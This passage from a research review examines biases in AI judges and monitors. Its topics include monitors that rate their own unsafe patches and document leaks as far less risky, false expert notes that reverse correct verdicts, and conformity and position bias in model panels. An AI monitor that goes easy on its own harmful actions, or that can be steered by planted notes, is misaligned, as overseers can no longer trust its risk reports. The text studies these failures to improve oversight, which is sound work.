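They also varied whether the model being tested had actually produced the action. This separates the effect of the slot from any effect of the model recognising its own work.

In the coding tests, models wrote patches (changes to a program's code) for real software problems, then rated the patches for correctness. For a security test, the team hid code comments that encouraged unsafe changes and kept the patches in which the model followed them. Other tests covered phishing emails, fake technical support and an email assistant that could leak confidential documents.

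#### Telling good patches from bad ones

The team used the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) to measure how well ratings separated working patches from failing ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge scores 1 and a judge that guesses scores 0.5.

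For example, suppose two working patches get ratings of 9 and 7, and two failing patches get 6 and 3. The working patch has the higher rating in all four pairs of one working and one failing patch, so the AUROC is 1. If the judge raises the first failing patch from 6 to 8, that patch has a higher rating than the working patch rated 7, and the AUROC falls to 3/4. Raising all four ratings by one point would have left the AUROC at 1.

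GPT-5 rated its own patches with an AUROC of 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 when the patch appeared in the previous turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. It would therefore put about one in 100 random pairs in the wrong order in a fresh context, compared with about eight and eleven in the other two formats, respectively.

The measure fell because GPT-5 raised its ratings of failing patches more than those of working ones. GPT-5 could tell the patches apart in a fresh context, so lack of knowledge can't explain the change.

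The difference also affected decisions. In one of the security tests, a monitor was five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch when the format presented the patch as the monitor's own. Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a leak of confidential documents a risk score of 9 or 10 in a fresh context but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large drops like this were five to ten times as common as large increases.

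Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer about risky code did not consistently reduce the bias. This is compatible with the near-neutral results for reasoning models in the previous experiments, which compared models with different training rather than varying how long a single model could reason. Those experiments also tested conflicting values and planted errors, which should bias a model less than an action it chose itself.

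### Why fixed examples make monitors look better

The bias was usually strongest when a model rated something it had just produced. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, had an AUROC of 0.99 on GPT-5's patches even in the formats that presented them as Claude's own. That comparison changes the judge as well as the author, but the team also tested many other pairs of authors and judges, and ratings rose most when author and judge were the same model.

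The assistant slot alone therefore doesn't explain the effect. Khullar and colleagues suggest that models recognise their own work, but did not identify how.

This creates a problem for developers, who often test monitors on a fixed set of examples written by people or other models. Suppose a test set contains 100 bad patches. The monitor rates 65 from 0 to 2, 30 at 3 or 4, and the other five higher. The developer blocks every patch rated below 5 and expects to catch 95% of bad patches.

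Now suppose the agent monitors its own work and rates each of its bad patches two points higher than it would rate a similar patch in the test set. The 65 worst patches still score below 5, but the 30 that would have scored 3 or 4 now pass. The monitor catches 65% of bad patches instead of 95%, even though the developer's test was accurate for the examples it contained.

Fixed examples can still reveal the bias. Khullar and colleagues found substantial shifts in some of their prewritten computer-use scenarios. The bias can also reverse. Seven of the ten models that rated the harmfulness of fixed essays were harsher on average when the essay appeared as their own. Gemma-3-27B was harsher by 2.42 points on a ten-point scale. A developer who relied on those essays could conclude that models are too critical of themselves.

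The experiments mostly involved single actions or short exchanges, so they don't show how strong the bias is after an agent has worked for hours. Only the patches came with tests to check whether a rating was right. For security and computer use, the team could show that the format changed the ratings but had less basis for measuring how accurate they were.

#### Does a fresh chat find more errors?

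A fresh context removes the cue that the model is reviewing its own action, but it also removes information about the task. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested whether a fresh context helps. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and Song added five errors to each. The same model then reviewed them in the original session or in a new one.

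Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of reported errors that were real with the share of real errors that the reviewer found. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6% and single reviews in the original session scored 27.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%, significantly worse than a review in a fresh session.

An earlier version of the paper reported a clear advantage over a single self-review. Song withdrew that conclusion after excluding one set of results that might not have been the model's unedited output.

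This doesn't refute the finding about self-attribution. Song planted the errors after the model had written the text, so the model was not defending its own mistakes, and Khullar and colleagues' results suggest the effect would be weaker in that case. The experiment suggests that a fresh chat won't turn a poor reviewer into a good one, since even the fresh reviews found only about 27% of the errors.

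### Does it matter if the prompt states who wrote the text?

Khullar and colleagues also tested whether naming the author changed how models rated insecure patches. In a fresh context, they told the model that it had written the patch, told it that another model had, or didn't mention an author. Each model's average ratings in the three conditions usually differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. Putting the patch in the model's own previous turn had a much larger effect.

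This result is closer than it seems to that of Chae and colleagues, who found that calling a selection of story ideas the judge's own raised the selection's score by 0.43 points. That shift is about 7% of the range of a seven-point scale, while half a point is 5% of the range from 0 to 10. Khullar and colleagues' result therefore rules out a large average effect of the label on security ratings, but not a small one.

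The tasks also differed. A patch may contain an identifiable security hole, which is equally dangerous whoever wrote it. A label has more room to influence scores for whether a set of story ideas is original or worth telling. Even in Chae and colleagues' test on research proposals, the label lowered scores for feasibility. If security ratings are more like feasibility ratings than originality ratings, we have no reason to expect a self-label to make a model more lenient.

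The size of each study matters too. In their main label experiment, Chae and colleagues collected 4,800 ratings of closely matched selections, enough to detect small shifts. Khullar and colleagues were looking for failures large enough to make a monitor miss a dangerous action, and they compared the label's effect with the much stronger effect of the model's own previous turn.

The most likely explanation is that a written label and a place in the conversation are different cues. A label only adds a claim about the author, while a patch placed in the model's previous turn also appears as the model's own action, which it then has to assess. No model appears in both studies, so differences between the models could also contribute. A direct test would give the same judges both tasks and vary the label and the message role independently. It should include patches written by the judge and by other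 models, because the effect of the previous turn depended on who had actually written the patch.

### Named authors in code review

Many developers now have one AI model write code and another review it. The reviewer may see which model wrote the code. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found that CodeRabbit, an automated reviewer, classified 35.0% of its comments on changes by Claude Code as suggestions for restructuring, compared with 10.5% of its comments on changes by GitHub's Copilot.

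The difference doesn't show that CodeRabbit reacted to the author's name, because the two agents may have worked on different projects, used different programming languages or made changes of different sizes. Their code may also have needed different kinds of improvement.

A 2026 experiment avoided these problems by changing only the name attached to a piece of code. It used 63 short Python functions, each in a correct version and a version with one bug. Three open models, Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, chose whether to merge the code immediately or test it first. In the main setup, testing took three minutes and merging a bug wasted two hours. To save time on average, a reviewer should therefore merge without testing only if the chance of a bug was below 3/120, or 2.5%.

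Author names changed these choices, but the reviewers differed in which authors they trusted. Gpt-oss-120b became more cautious whenever the prompt named an author. It was least cautious about models from OpenAI, its own developer, and most cautious about Google's Gemma models, whose names changed 34 of its 126 decisions from merging to testing. Qwen3.6-27B trusted Anthropic's models most and its own family least. None of the three reviewers consistently favoured models from its own country.

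A model's record of bugs could be legitimate evidence about its code, but it can't explain all of the results, because invented names, which have no record, also affected Qwen3.6-27B. They raised its average probability of merging by about 8 percentage points with English instructions and lowered it by about 2 with Polish ones, although the code was identical.

The effect of names on review quality is less clear because the experiment averaged the probability of merging over correct and buggy code. A trusted name could have helped good code through, let more bugs in, or both. Without a name, Qwen3.6-27B gave merging an average probability of 16% for correct code and 9% for buggy code, so it was already poor at telling them apart. The reviewers also answered without reasoning first, like the models in the experiment with physicians' endorsements, and might have relied less on names if they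 had traced the code.

### False notes to judges that can check the facts

Some judges can not only read a log but also run the agent's code, query a database or open the files the agent changed. They should therefore depend less on claims about the work. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Grounded but Not Immune* by adding a short note to the judge's prompt claiming that an expert had already assessed the agent's work.

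The judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B. They assessed tasks involving software, files, databases and web research, for which the researchers could independently check whether the agent had succeeded. Each judge assessed each case three times without the note and three times with it, and the researchers took the majority verdict. The note always contradicted the judge's original verdict, so it was false whenever that verdict was right.

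The note reversed up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the set of tasks. In one case, an agent had to move 200 rows into a new database. The judge queried the database and confirmed that all 200 were there, but then followed the note and failed the agent. As with the security engineer in the folder example, an expert's opinion should count for little once the judge has checked the facts for itself.

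#### Finding the evidence and ignoring it

Brown and colleagues used three other models to classify each harmful reversal by whether the judge stopped investigating too soon, invented evidence, or reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note. Deference accounted for 67% of Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals and about 75% of Opus's. The two open judges' harmful reversals were spread more evenly across the three types.

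Opus 4.7 was one of the three classifying models and made the final decision when all three disagreed, so it helped classify its own failures. Still, cases like the database one show that a judge can fail to use decisive evidence it has.

When they investigated for longer, the two Claude judges reversed more correct verdicts, while the open judges reversed fewer. The Claude judges may have spent longer on difficult cases, where verdicts may be easier to reverse regardless of the extra work, so this result doesn't show that investigating makes Claude models easier to mislead. To separate these explanations, the team would have to vary how long a judge could investigate the same case.

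The note had about half as much effect in an assistant message in the middle of the log as in the system message or in a user message at the end. Models may give less weight to claims in assistant messages, but the note's role and position changed together, so either could explain the difference.

On four of the five sets of tasks, it was easier to make a judge reject good work with a false note claiming failure than accept bad work with a false note claiming success. The exception was a set of software problems, where the agent's log often included passing tests. Judges may find a passing test hard to dismiss, though the researchers also suspect that the models had seen some of these widely used problems in training.

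When the note contradicted it, Sonnet 4.6 corrected 30% of its wrong verdicts but also abandoned 18% of its correct ones. At those rates, a note that always contradicted Sonnet would lower its overall accuracy if Sonnet was right more than 62.5% of the time on its own.

About a third of the helpful changes came from a check that the judge had skipped the first time. In the rest, the judge reached the right verdict without investigating any better, so a false note might have persuaded it just as easily.

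## Panels of models that see who said what

In the debates examined so far, the speakers argued for opposing answers and a separate judge decided. Researchers also use "debate" for a setup without assigned sides or a separate judge, in which several models answer the same question, read one another's answers, revise their own, and settle the result by a vote or an average. Each model judges the others' answers when it already has one of its own, so it may matter whether the prompt reveals which model wrote each answer.

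### Weighing one's own answer against a peer's

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, studied panels of five copies of the same model. Each copy answered a question, read its own answer alongside one other copy's, and then answered again. Among cases where the two first answers differed, conformity is the share in which the copy switched to its peer's answer, and obstinacy is the share in which it kept its own. The two can add up to less than 1 because a copy can also switch to a third answer.

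High conformity isn't necessarily a fault, since the copy may have had little confidence in its first answer. To separate confidence from the effect of the label, Choi, Zhu and Li describe each copy's belief in an answer as a number. The copy gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the total belief. When it reads the two answers, it adds one weight to its own and another to its peer's. After this update:

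- conformity = (belief in peer's answer + peer weight) / total
- obstinacy = (belief in own answer + own weight) / total

The total is the sum of all the beliefs and both weights. Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

- conformity - obstinacy = [(belief in peer's answer - belief in own answer) + (peer weight - own weight)] / total

The first difference in the square brackets is the belief term, and the second is the identity term. If the copy treats both sources alike, the identity term is zero.

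Suppose a panel is deciding whether the agent in the earlier example was right to delete the folder. One copy answers "unsafe", with a belief of 3 in that answer and 2 in its peer's answer, "safe". Before reading anything, it would answer "unsafe" 60% of the time. It then adds a weight of 1 for its own answer and 2 for its peer's, which brings the total to 8. Conformity is (2 + 2)/8 and obstinacy is (3 + 1)/8, so both equal 4/8. The copy is now as likely to switch as to stay, because the extra weight on the peer's answer has cancelled the copy's stronger belief in its own.

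With equal weights of 1.5, the total would still be 8, but conformity would be 3.5/8 and obstinacy 4.5/8, a gap of -1/8. A gap of zero therefore doesn't show that the labels had no effect. To measure their effect, the researchers subtract the gap without labels from the gap with labels, which here gives 0 - (-1/8), or 1/8.

### Removing the labels

In the standard prompt, the copy's own answer appears first, labelled its "most recent opinion", followed by the other agent's. The anonymous version lists both as agents' opinions, in random order. Choi, Zhu and Li compared the two prompts using five open models and four sets of questions. The table shows the gap between conformity and obstinacy on the professional medicine questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test. A positive gap means the copies adopted their peer's answer more often than they kept their own.

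| Model | Gap with labels | Gap without labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B | 0.608 | 0.024 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.435 | 0.027 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.236 | 0.036 |
| Llama-8B | 0.151 | -0.157 |
| Mistral-7B | -0.082 | -0.067 |

With labels, Qwen-32B adopted its peer's answer in 80.0% of disagreements and kept its own in 19.2%. Without labels, it adopted its peer's answer in 51.2% and kept its own in 48.8%. The standard prompt moved copies towards their peers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, and both exceptions involved Mistral-7B.

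Without labels, the design should produce a small gap for any model. The copies are identical, the order is random and nothing marks which answer is a copy's own, so a copy cannot favour its own answer. Even a model that ignored the arguments and always chose the first answer would have a gap near zero. The result shows that something in the standard prompt made the copies' choices lopsided, but it does not show that the anonymous copies weighed the arguments well. Llama-8B's gap of -0.157 must come from chance or from an unintended difference between the copies' situations, so small differences in the table are weak evidence of bias.

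The labels may not cause the whole change, either. The standard prompt always puts the peer's answer last, while the anonymous prompt randomises the order. A model that favours whichever answer comes last would therefore seem to defer to its peer under the standard prompt. Keeping the labels but randomising the order would separate the two effects.

#### Accuracy barely changed

Choi, Zhu and Li compared accuracy with and without labels for three of the models and found it largely unchanged, as their theory predicts. Suppose each copy has a belief of 3 in the right answer and 2 in a wrong one, so it is right 60% of the time. The answers it reads come from identical copies, so they are also right 60% of the time on average. If the weights it gives its own answer and its peer's add up to 3, then on average 1.8 goes to the right answer and 1.2 to the wrong one. The copy's chance of being right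 afterwards is (3 + 1.8)/8, which is still 60%. This average is the same however the copy divides the weight between itself and its peer.

The calculation only counts answers, so it can't rule out a gain from a copy recognising the better argument. There was some sign of such a gain on the medical questions. Removing the labels reduced the rate at which Qwen-32B abandoned a right answer for a peer's wrong one by 64.3%, but reduced the rate at which it corrected a wrong answer when the peer was right by only 14.9%.

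Even changes of that size may hardly affect overall accuracy if disagreements are rare. Suppose that, in a set of 1,000 answers, 50 right copies meet a wrong peer and 50 wrong copies meet a right one. With labels, 30 of the right copies give up their answer and 45 of the wrong ones correct theirs, for a net gain of 15 right answers. If removing the labels lowers those numbers by the reported percentages, they fall to about 11 and 38, for a net gain of 27. That is only 12 more right answers in 1,000, and some of them might not change the result of a majority vote.

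#### More rounds, more peers and a doctor

The measured effect of the labels grew in a second round of discussion. It shrank when Qwen-7B faced four disagreeing peers instead of one, perhaps because being outnumbered influences a model whether or not the labels show which answer is its own.

The researchers also gave Qwen-7B copies different personas, including a doctor and a general assistant, to see whether anonymity would stop a panel from using its expert. With the standard prompt, other copies adopted the doctor's answer in 52% of disagreements and the assistant's in 64%. Without labels, both rates fell by a third. But the two personas were about equally accurate on their own, so the doctor had no real expertise for the panel to use. The published prompt also describes a peer's answer only as an "agent opinion", so the other copies may not have known which answer came from the doctor.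 The samples could be as small as 23 and 14 disagreements respectively, judging by the percentages. The experiment doesn't show whether names would help a panel whose members really differ in expertise.

### Does discussion make judges more consistent?

Some developers use panels to compare or score other models' work, hoping that several judges will correct one another's biases. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Many Minds*, tested this by swapping the order of the answers in 919 pairs. In one arrangement, a judge scored both answers, a critic challenged the scores, and the judge could revise them, for up to three rounds. The table shows how often the judge's verdict stayed the same after the swap on the 480 pairs from MT-Bench. The "order-blind critic" is an older Qwen model that the team altered so that the order of the answers could not affect it.

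| Judge | Critic | Before discussion | After one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3 | 82.1% | 71.5% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 79.3% | 66.7% | 64.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.3-70B | 81.4% | 77.3% | 72.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Order-blind critic | 79.3% | 81.7% | 83.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Order-blind critic | 81.4% | 80.2% | 82.1% |

Across all pairings with ordinary critics, consistency fell by about nine percentage points in the first round (95% confidence interval 7.1 to 11.7) and did not recover. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies position bias.

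Like a flip rate, however, consistency doesn't show whether the changed verdicts favour one position. The prompt also tells the critic to find weaknesses in the judge's evaluation. Suppose a judge is consistent on 82% of pairs, and the critic causes it to reverse one verdict in ten, regardless of the order. The two verdicts on a pair then both stand or both reverse 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so consistency falls to about 70% (0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.18). This is almost exactly the drop for DeepSeek-V3, although the judge's bias towards either position hasn't increased.

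Discussion may simply make verdicts less stable. That would also explain why consistency fell after one round in the other tests, where the team lengthened an answer, claimed that most people preferred one answer, or asked the models to reason first. Running the same discussions more than once would show whether it does.

The order-blind critic helped most with GPT-4o-mini. With Llama-3.3-70B on the other 439 pairs, consistency fell from 82.3% before discussion to 78.8% after three rounds with this critic. Removing one member's position bias therefore doesn't always make a discussion better than a single judge.

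#### Independent verdicts

In a second arrangement, several models judged the answers separately. A "meta-judge" then read their verdicts in random order and either selected one or wrote its own. The meta-judge's position consistency did not differ significantly from that of the same model judging alone (95% confidence interval for the difference: -0.6 to +0.9 points).

Meta-judges that were given four independent verdicts and then wrote their own were slightly more consistent than single judges. For example, GPT-4o-mini's consistency rose from 79.3% to 85.4% on the set of 439 pairs. This was one of many comparisons and only just reached statistical significance, so it is weak evidence that larger panels reduce position bias. Adding the order-blind model's verdict to the pool made little difference, and meta-judges selected it less often than they would have by choosing at random.

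### A strict judge and a lenient judge

Developers sometimes give panel members contrasting roles so that they notice different things. *Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) paired a strict judge with a lenient one. The two scored a text from 1 to 5, then read each other's scores and reasons and revised their own four times. The final score was the average of the two. Six models each played both roles, on 600 Korean essays and 700 English news summaries that people had also scored.

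| Source of the score | Average for essays | Average for summaries |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.49 | 4.29 |
| Single judge | 3.35 | 3.94 |
| Strict judge alone | 2.73 | 3.67 |
| Strict and lenient judges | 2.90 | 3.83 |
| Two neutral judges | 3.25 | 3.96 |
| Strict and lenient judges, scores hidden | 2.77 | 3.67 |

The strict judge influenced the mixed panel's scores more than the lenient one did. The panel scored the essays 0.59 points lower than people did, but the gap would have been 0.33 points if the two roles had averaged out. For the summaries, the panel scored 0.45 points lower than people did, while the midpoint of the two roles was again 0.33 points lower.

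The instructions for revising scores may be part of the reason. In the essay task, the strict judge "may raise" a score that was too harsh, while the lenient judge must lower any high score it gave without evidence. In the summary task, the instructions were more even, and the panel fell only about half as far below the midpoint. The two tasks differ in many other ways, so this comparison is suggestive at best. Song and colleagues could test this explanation by giving both judges the same revision instructions and letting only their initial instructions differ.

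The discussion did less harm than the roles. Two neutral judges matched the human scores about as closely as a single judge did on the summaries, and somewhat less closely on the essays. When the strict and lenient judges saw each other's reasons but not each other's scores, the results were worse on average. The strict judge's influence therefore didn't depend on the lenient judge seeing a low score and moving towards it.

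Agreement between the judges was a poor sign of accuracy. Qwen3.5-9B's strict and lenient judges began a point apart on the essays and were within 0.09 points of each other after one exchange, but their scores were far below the human average. Gemma-3-4B's two judges stayed about 0.6 points apart throughout, yet their average remained close to the human average.

A lenient judge working alone had smaller errors than the ordinary single judge on both tasks, but it was worse at ranking the texts. People had given fairly high scores, so any judge that raised its scores would come closer to theirs without getting better at telling good texts from bad ones.

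### When one speaker has a title

A title such as "Expert" suggests only that the speaker deserves respect, whereas the strict judge's instructions told it how to behave. *Belief in Authority* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested titles in 12-turn conversations about which of two texts was better. An ordinary speaker, called "General Public", opened each conversation, and a second speaker had one of nine titles. The team asked each speaker for its verdict but kept these verdicts out of the conversation. They measured how often the ordinary speaker's verdict at different turns matched the titled speaker's verdict at turn 2.

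The titles came from a theory of social power. Judge, Foreman and Management stood for formal position, Supervisor, Leader and Mentor for personal respect, and Specialist, Expert and Attorney for knowledge. The table gives the average rise in agreement between turns 1 and 4 for each group, in percentage points. The texts came from two collections, FairEval and Topical-Chat.

| Model and texts | Formal position | Personal respect | Knowledge |
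|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, FairEval | 1.6 | 8.4 | 7.9 |
| GPT-4o, Topical-Chat | 10.0 | 18.3 | 14.4 |
| DeepSeek R1, FairEval | 10.4 | 11.7 | 10.4 |
| DeepSeek R1, Topical-Chat | 10.6 | 9.4 | 8.3 |

Choi, Kwon and colleagues conclude that respect and knowledge influence both GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 more than formal position does. Their figures support this for GPT-4o but not for DeepSeek R1, where formal position had about as much influence as the other two.

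Agreement can rise because the second speaker argued well rather than because of a title. To separate the two, the team took finished conversations between two ordinary speakers and changed only the second speaker's title. When both speakers were ordinary, GPT-4o's verdicts on the FairEval texts matched in 91.3% of cases at the start and 98.8% by turn 4. When the second speaker was labelled "Expert", the figures were 65.0% and 70.0%.

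The title thus made the second speaker's verdict less likely to match the first speaker's. The researchers suggest that models with titles hold their position while ordinary speakers adapt, so the titled speaker prevails without the other actively deferring to it. The low starting agreement fits the claim that titled models hold their position. The claim that ordinary speakers adapt is less secure, because GPT-4o's ordinary speaker ended up agreeing with an expert much less often than with another ordinary speaker. For DeepSeek R1 on the same texts, agreement at turn 4 was 98.8% with either label.

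GPT-4o's frequent ties complicate the comparison. In the original conversations, its titled speakers gave both texts the same score in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the title and the texts, and the ordinary speaker tended not to follow them. DeepSeek R1 rarely declared ties. A title may therefore appear to have little influence because the speaker who holds it often declares a tie.

The team chose texts with no agreed right answer so that the speakers wouldn't converge on the truth. As with the divided legal cases, the results can't show whether the influence improved the verdict.

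### Reading a panel from outside

A judge outside the panel may see only its final vote. When three reviewers who are each right 70% of the time agree on a yes-or-no question, their verdict is right about 93% of the time if they judged independently, but only 70% of the time if two of them copied the first. The outside judge would do better to see the answers members gave before reading one another's, along with any new evidence that changed their minds.

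An outsider who reads only part of a large panel's discussion can also mistake local agreement for consensus, depending on which models see each other's answers. In *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels*, Hirota, Kanna and colleagues (2026) placed 50 models in a ring, where each repeatedly estimated a time of day after reading its neighbours' estimates. In all 20 trials with GPT-5-mini at low or medium reasoning effort, neighbours' final estimates were close together, but the estimates of the whole panel were spread around the clock. The starting estimates already ran around the ring in order, so the models may only have preserved that pattern. When the researchers kept the number of peers the same but mixed up who could see whom, the panel reached a common time in all 25 of the main trials.

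The label effect that Choi, Zhu and Li measured doesn't predict how an outside judge will treat two debaters. The copies in their study chose between an answer marked as their own and someone else's, but an outside judge usually has no answer of its own in the transcript. Their main experiment also didn't identify any peer as a particular model or expert. Researchers could swap the source labels on a finished panel discussion, as on a finished debate, with and without the members' first answers. That would show whether an outside judge relies less on titles when the transcript shows who changed their mind and why.

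## Corrections, their costs and their effect on debate as training

Developers can try to reduce a judge's bias by changing what it reads, asking it for more than one verdict, or training it to ignore misleading cues. Adding judges to a panel doesn't reliably remove a bias they share.

| Correction | Cue it targets | Cost | What can remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | Speaking order, presentation position | Almost none | Errors in individual verdicts |
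| Judging both orders | Presentation position | A second judgment | Split verdicts, and errors made twice |
| Neutral or shuffled labels | Side label | The judge may lose track of who argues for what | Clues to each side in the speeches |
| Removing names | Source label | Real evidence about expertise | Writing style |
| Fresh context for review | Message role, ownership | An extra call and lost information about the task | Recognition of the judge's own style |
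| Training the judge | Any cue the training examples vary | Labelled examples and computing time | Other cues, and overcorrection |

### Random order and judging both orders

A hypothetical judge is right 80% of the time when the truthful side speaks last and 60% when that side speaks first. The debaters write their speeches simultaneously, so a researcher can reverse the order without putting a reply before the argument it answers. The table sorts 100 of these debates by the judge's verdict in each order.

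| Debates | Truthful side last | Truthful side first |
|---|---|---|
| 55 | Right | Right |
| 25 | Right | Wrong |
| 5 | Wrong | Right |
| 15 | Wrong | Wrong |

If the speaking order is random, the judge is right 70% of the time and neither side has an advantage on average. That may be enough for comparing two debate protocols, where only the average matters. But the verdict in 30 of the 100 debates still depends on the order, which matters to someone who relies on a single verdict.

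Judging each debate in both orders identifies the 30 where the verdict changes with the order. If the developer keeps only the verdicts that agree, 70 debates remain, and the judge is right on 55 of them, or 79%. The rise from 70% to 79% comes entirely from dropping debates where the judge was right half the time. Judging twice doesn't correct the 15 verdicts that were wrong in both orders, and these look as dependable as the 55 right ones.

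Comparing judges by their accuracy on the remaining cases can therefore be misleading. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, had two sizes of Google's Gemma 4 model compare 15,000 pairs of short arguments in both orders. They checked the verdicts against human ratings of argument quality.

| Judge | Pairs with no consistent winner | Agreement with people on the other pairs | Agreeing verdicts as a share of all pairs |
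|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, 4B | 33.5% | 78.5% | 52% |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 10.7% | 80.4% | 72% |

The two judges look about equally good when only their consistent verdicts are counted. But for every 100 pairs, the larger judge gave about 20 more verdicts that were both consistent and in agreement with people. When the human ratings of two arguments were close, even consistent verdicts matched them only 55% of the time for the smaller judge and 57% for the larger one.

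### What to do with split verdicts

Tossing a coin for the 30 split debates would get 15 of them right on average. Overall accuracy would return to 70%, the same as judging each debate once in a random order, but with twice as many judgments. The direction of the split doesn't show who was telling the truth either, because the judge picked whoever spoke last in 25 of the 30 debates and whoever spoke first in the other five.

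A developer could send the split cases to a person. If that person were right on 90% of them, overall accuracy would be 82% (55 + 27 out of 100), and the person would review only 30% of the debates. The gain would be smaller if people also found the split cases hard.

Another option is to average the judge's confidence over both orders. The judge in the earlier example starts with odds of 2 to 1 in favour of the first slot, and the content multiplies the odds by 1.5 in favour of the better answer. This judge gives the better answer a 75% chance when it comes first and 43% when it comes second. The two verdicts disagree, but the average is 59%, so the better answer wins.

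Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested this on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the preferred answer is known. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, could pick either answer or call a tie. When the researchers turned the output for each order into a verdict and then combined the two verdicts, accuracy was 56.7%, with ties counted as half right. When they averaged the probabilities from both orders before choosing a verdict, accuracy was 73.1%. The gain came from pairs where the two orders gave different verdicts, because the two methods otherwise give the same result.

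In a similar comparison without the tie option, averaging raised GPT-4o's accuracy by less than one point, probably because there were fewer split verdicts to settle. Averaging also needs probabilities that reflect some doubt, and GPT-4o's final probabilities were close to 0% or 100% when it explained its reasoning first. If a judge gives the first slot 99% in both orders, each answer averages 50% and averaging can't pick a winner.

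#### Changing the layout

Some corrections try to make position matter less in the first place. *Split and Merge* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) cut each answer into several parts and alternated them, so that the judge read the first part of both answers before the second part of either. When the judges only had to name the better answer, consistency rose from 93.4% to 97.0% for GPT-4 and from 28.3% to 83.3% for Claude 2.

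Retrying may explain part of the rise in consistency. If the first way of splitting the answers gave inconsistent verdicts, the system tried another and accepted any consistent result. A judge that chose at random would be consistent on 50% of pairs with one attempt and 75% with two. But two independent attempts at Claude 2's original rate would reach only about 49%, so the layout itself seems to have helped.

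Scoring each answer in a separate prompt removes the effect of answer order, although the order of scores in the rubric can still matter. The effect on accuracy depends on the judge. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B was more accurate when it scored answers separately (79.3%, against 76.8% for the best method that showed both), but GPT-4o was more accurate when it compared them directly (90.5%, against 88.0%). Separate scoring doesn't suit a debate, where the judge has to see whether one side answered the other.

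### What remains after anonymisation

Neutral labels avoid some of the associations that come with "A" and "B" or "Pro" and "Con". Shuffling the labels between sides also stops a preference for one label from always helping the same side, but the shuffle must be independent of speaking order.

For *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) recorded 7,560 one-minute conversations between voice models and had an AI judge, Opus 5, do part of the scoring from anonymised transcripts. "Speaker A" was always the model that spoke first. Each model opened equally often, so the researchers expected any position bias to cancel out across the recordings.

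That protects a model's average score, but the label still shows who spoke first. If the judge favoured Speaker A, individual conversations could still get the wrong score, and nobody could tell whether the bias came from the letter or from speaking first. Assigning the letters at random would separate the two effects, although the judge could still see who spoke first.

Even after the developer removes names from the headings, the speeches can contain clues about who is speaking. A debater may write "as a security engineer" or address its opponent by name. If the developer replaces these phrases inconsistently, the judge may lose track of who is answering whom.

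Writing style is harder to remove. Popov found that Gemini 4 Argon favoured texts from its own model family even when the filenames didn't name an author. A developer could have another model rewrite every speech in the same style, but the rewrite might drop an important qualification or introduce a mistake. The new style might also be one that a particular judge favours.

A classifier can test anonymisation by guessing the author of each text. If it does better than chance, the texts still contain clues to their source. If it doesn't, that is weaker evidence that anonymisation worked, because a judge can favour short sentences or confident wording without knowing who wrote them.

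A developer can replace "security engineer" with "reviewer 2" in an agent's log, but should keep the labels that separate the user's requests from text on web pages. Anonymity doesn't guarantee better answers. When Choi, Zhu and Li hid from panel members which answers were their own, accuracy hardly changed.

Having a model review its own work in a new chat has had mixed results. It helped GPT-5 rate its patches, but in Song's test it had no clear advantage over a single review. The new chat should include the user's request and permissions, because the judge can't otherwise tell whether the agent exceeded them.

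### Training judges to ignore cues

Developers can train a judge against position bias directly if they have answer pairs with known right answers. One of the training methods in *J1* (2025) gives the judge a reward of 1 only if it picks the right answer in both orders. A judge that always picks the first answer would get no reward under this rule, but would get half the possible reward if training checked only one random order. *MJ1* (2026) extends the idea to judges that handle images as well as text.

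The requirement to be right matters because consistency alone is easy to achieve. For example, a judge that always picked the longer answer would give the same verdict in either order.

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained judges to resist a wider range of cues. Their test set, JudgeBiasBench, covers 12 biases, including position, length, invented citations, confident wording and claims that most people prefer one answer. They measure a judge's sensitivity as the share of its correct verdicts that become wrong when they add a misleading cue.

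The position test puts the better answer first, then moves it to second. This move reversed 7.9% of DeepSeek-R1's correct verdicts, 25.4% of Kimi-K2's and 52.8% of GPT-3.5's. But the test detects only a preference for the first position. A judge that favours the second position would look robust, because the move helps the better answer.

The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as a judge. They also trained a copy without the bias examples, to separate the effect of those examples from that of ordinary practice at judging. The last column gives results on JudgeBench, where a verdict counted only if it was right in both orders.

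| Training | Sensitivity to cues | Accuracy without the cue | Accuracy with the cue | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 71.8% | 61.4% | 37.1% |
| Ordinary examples | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% | 53.4% |
| With bias examples | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% | 49.7% |

Ordinary training accounts for about six points of the 16-point fall in sensitivity. Adding the bias examples roughly halved the remaining sensitivity, but also lowered scores on all four general tests by 0.7 to 3.7 points compared with ordinary training.

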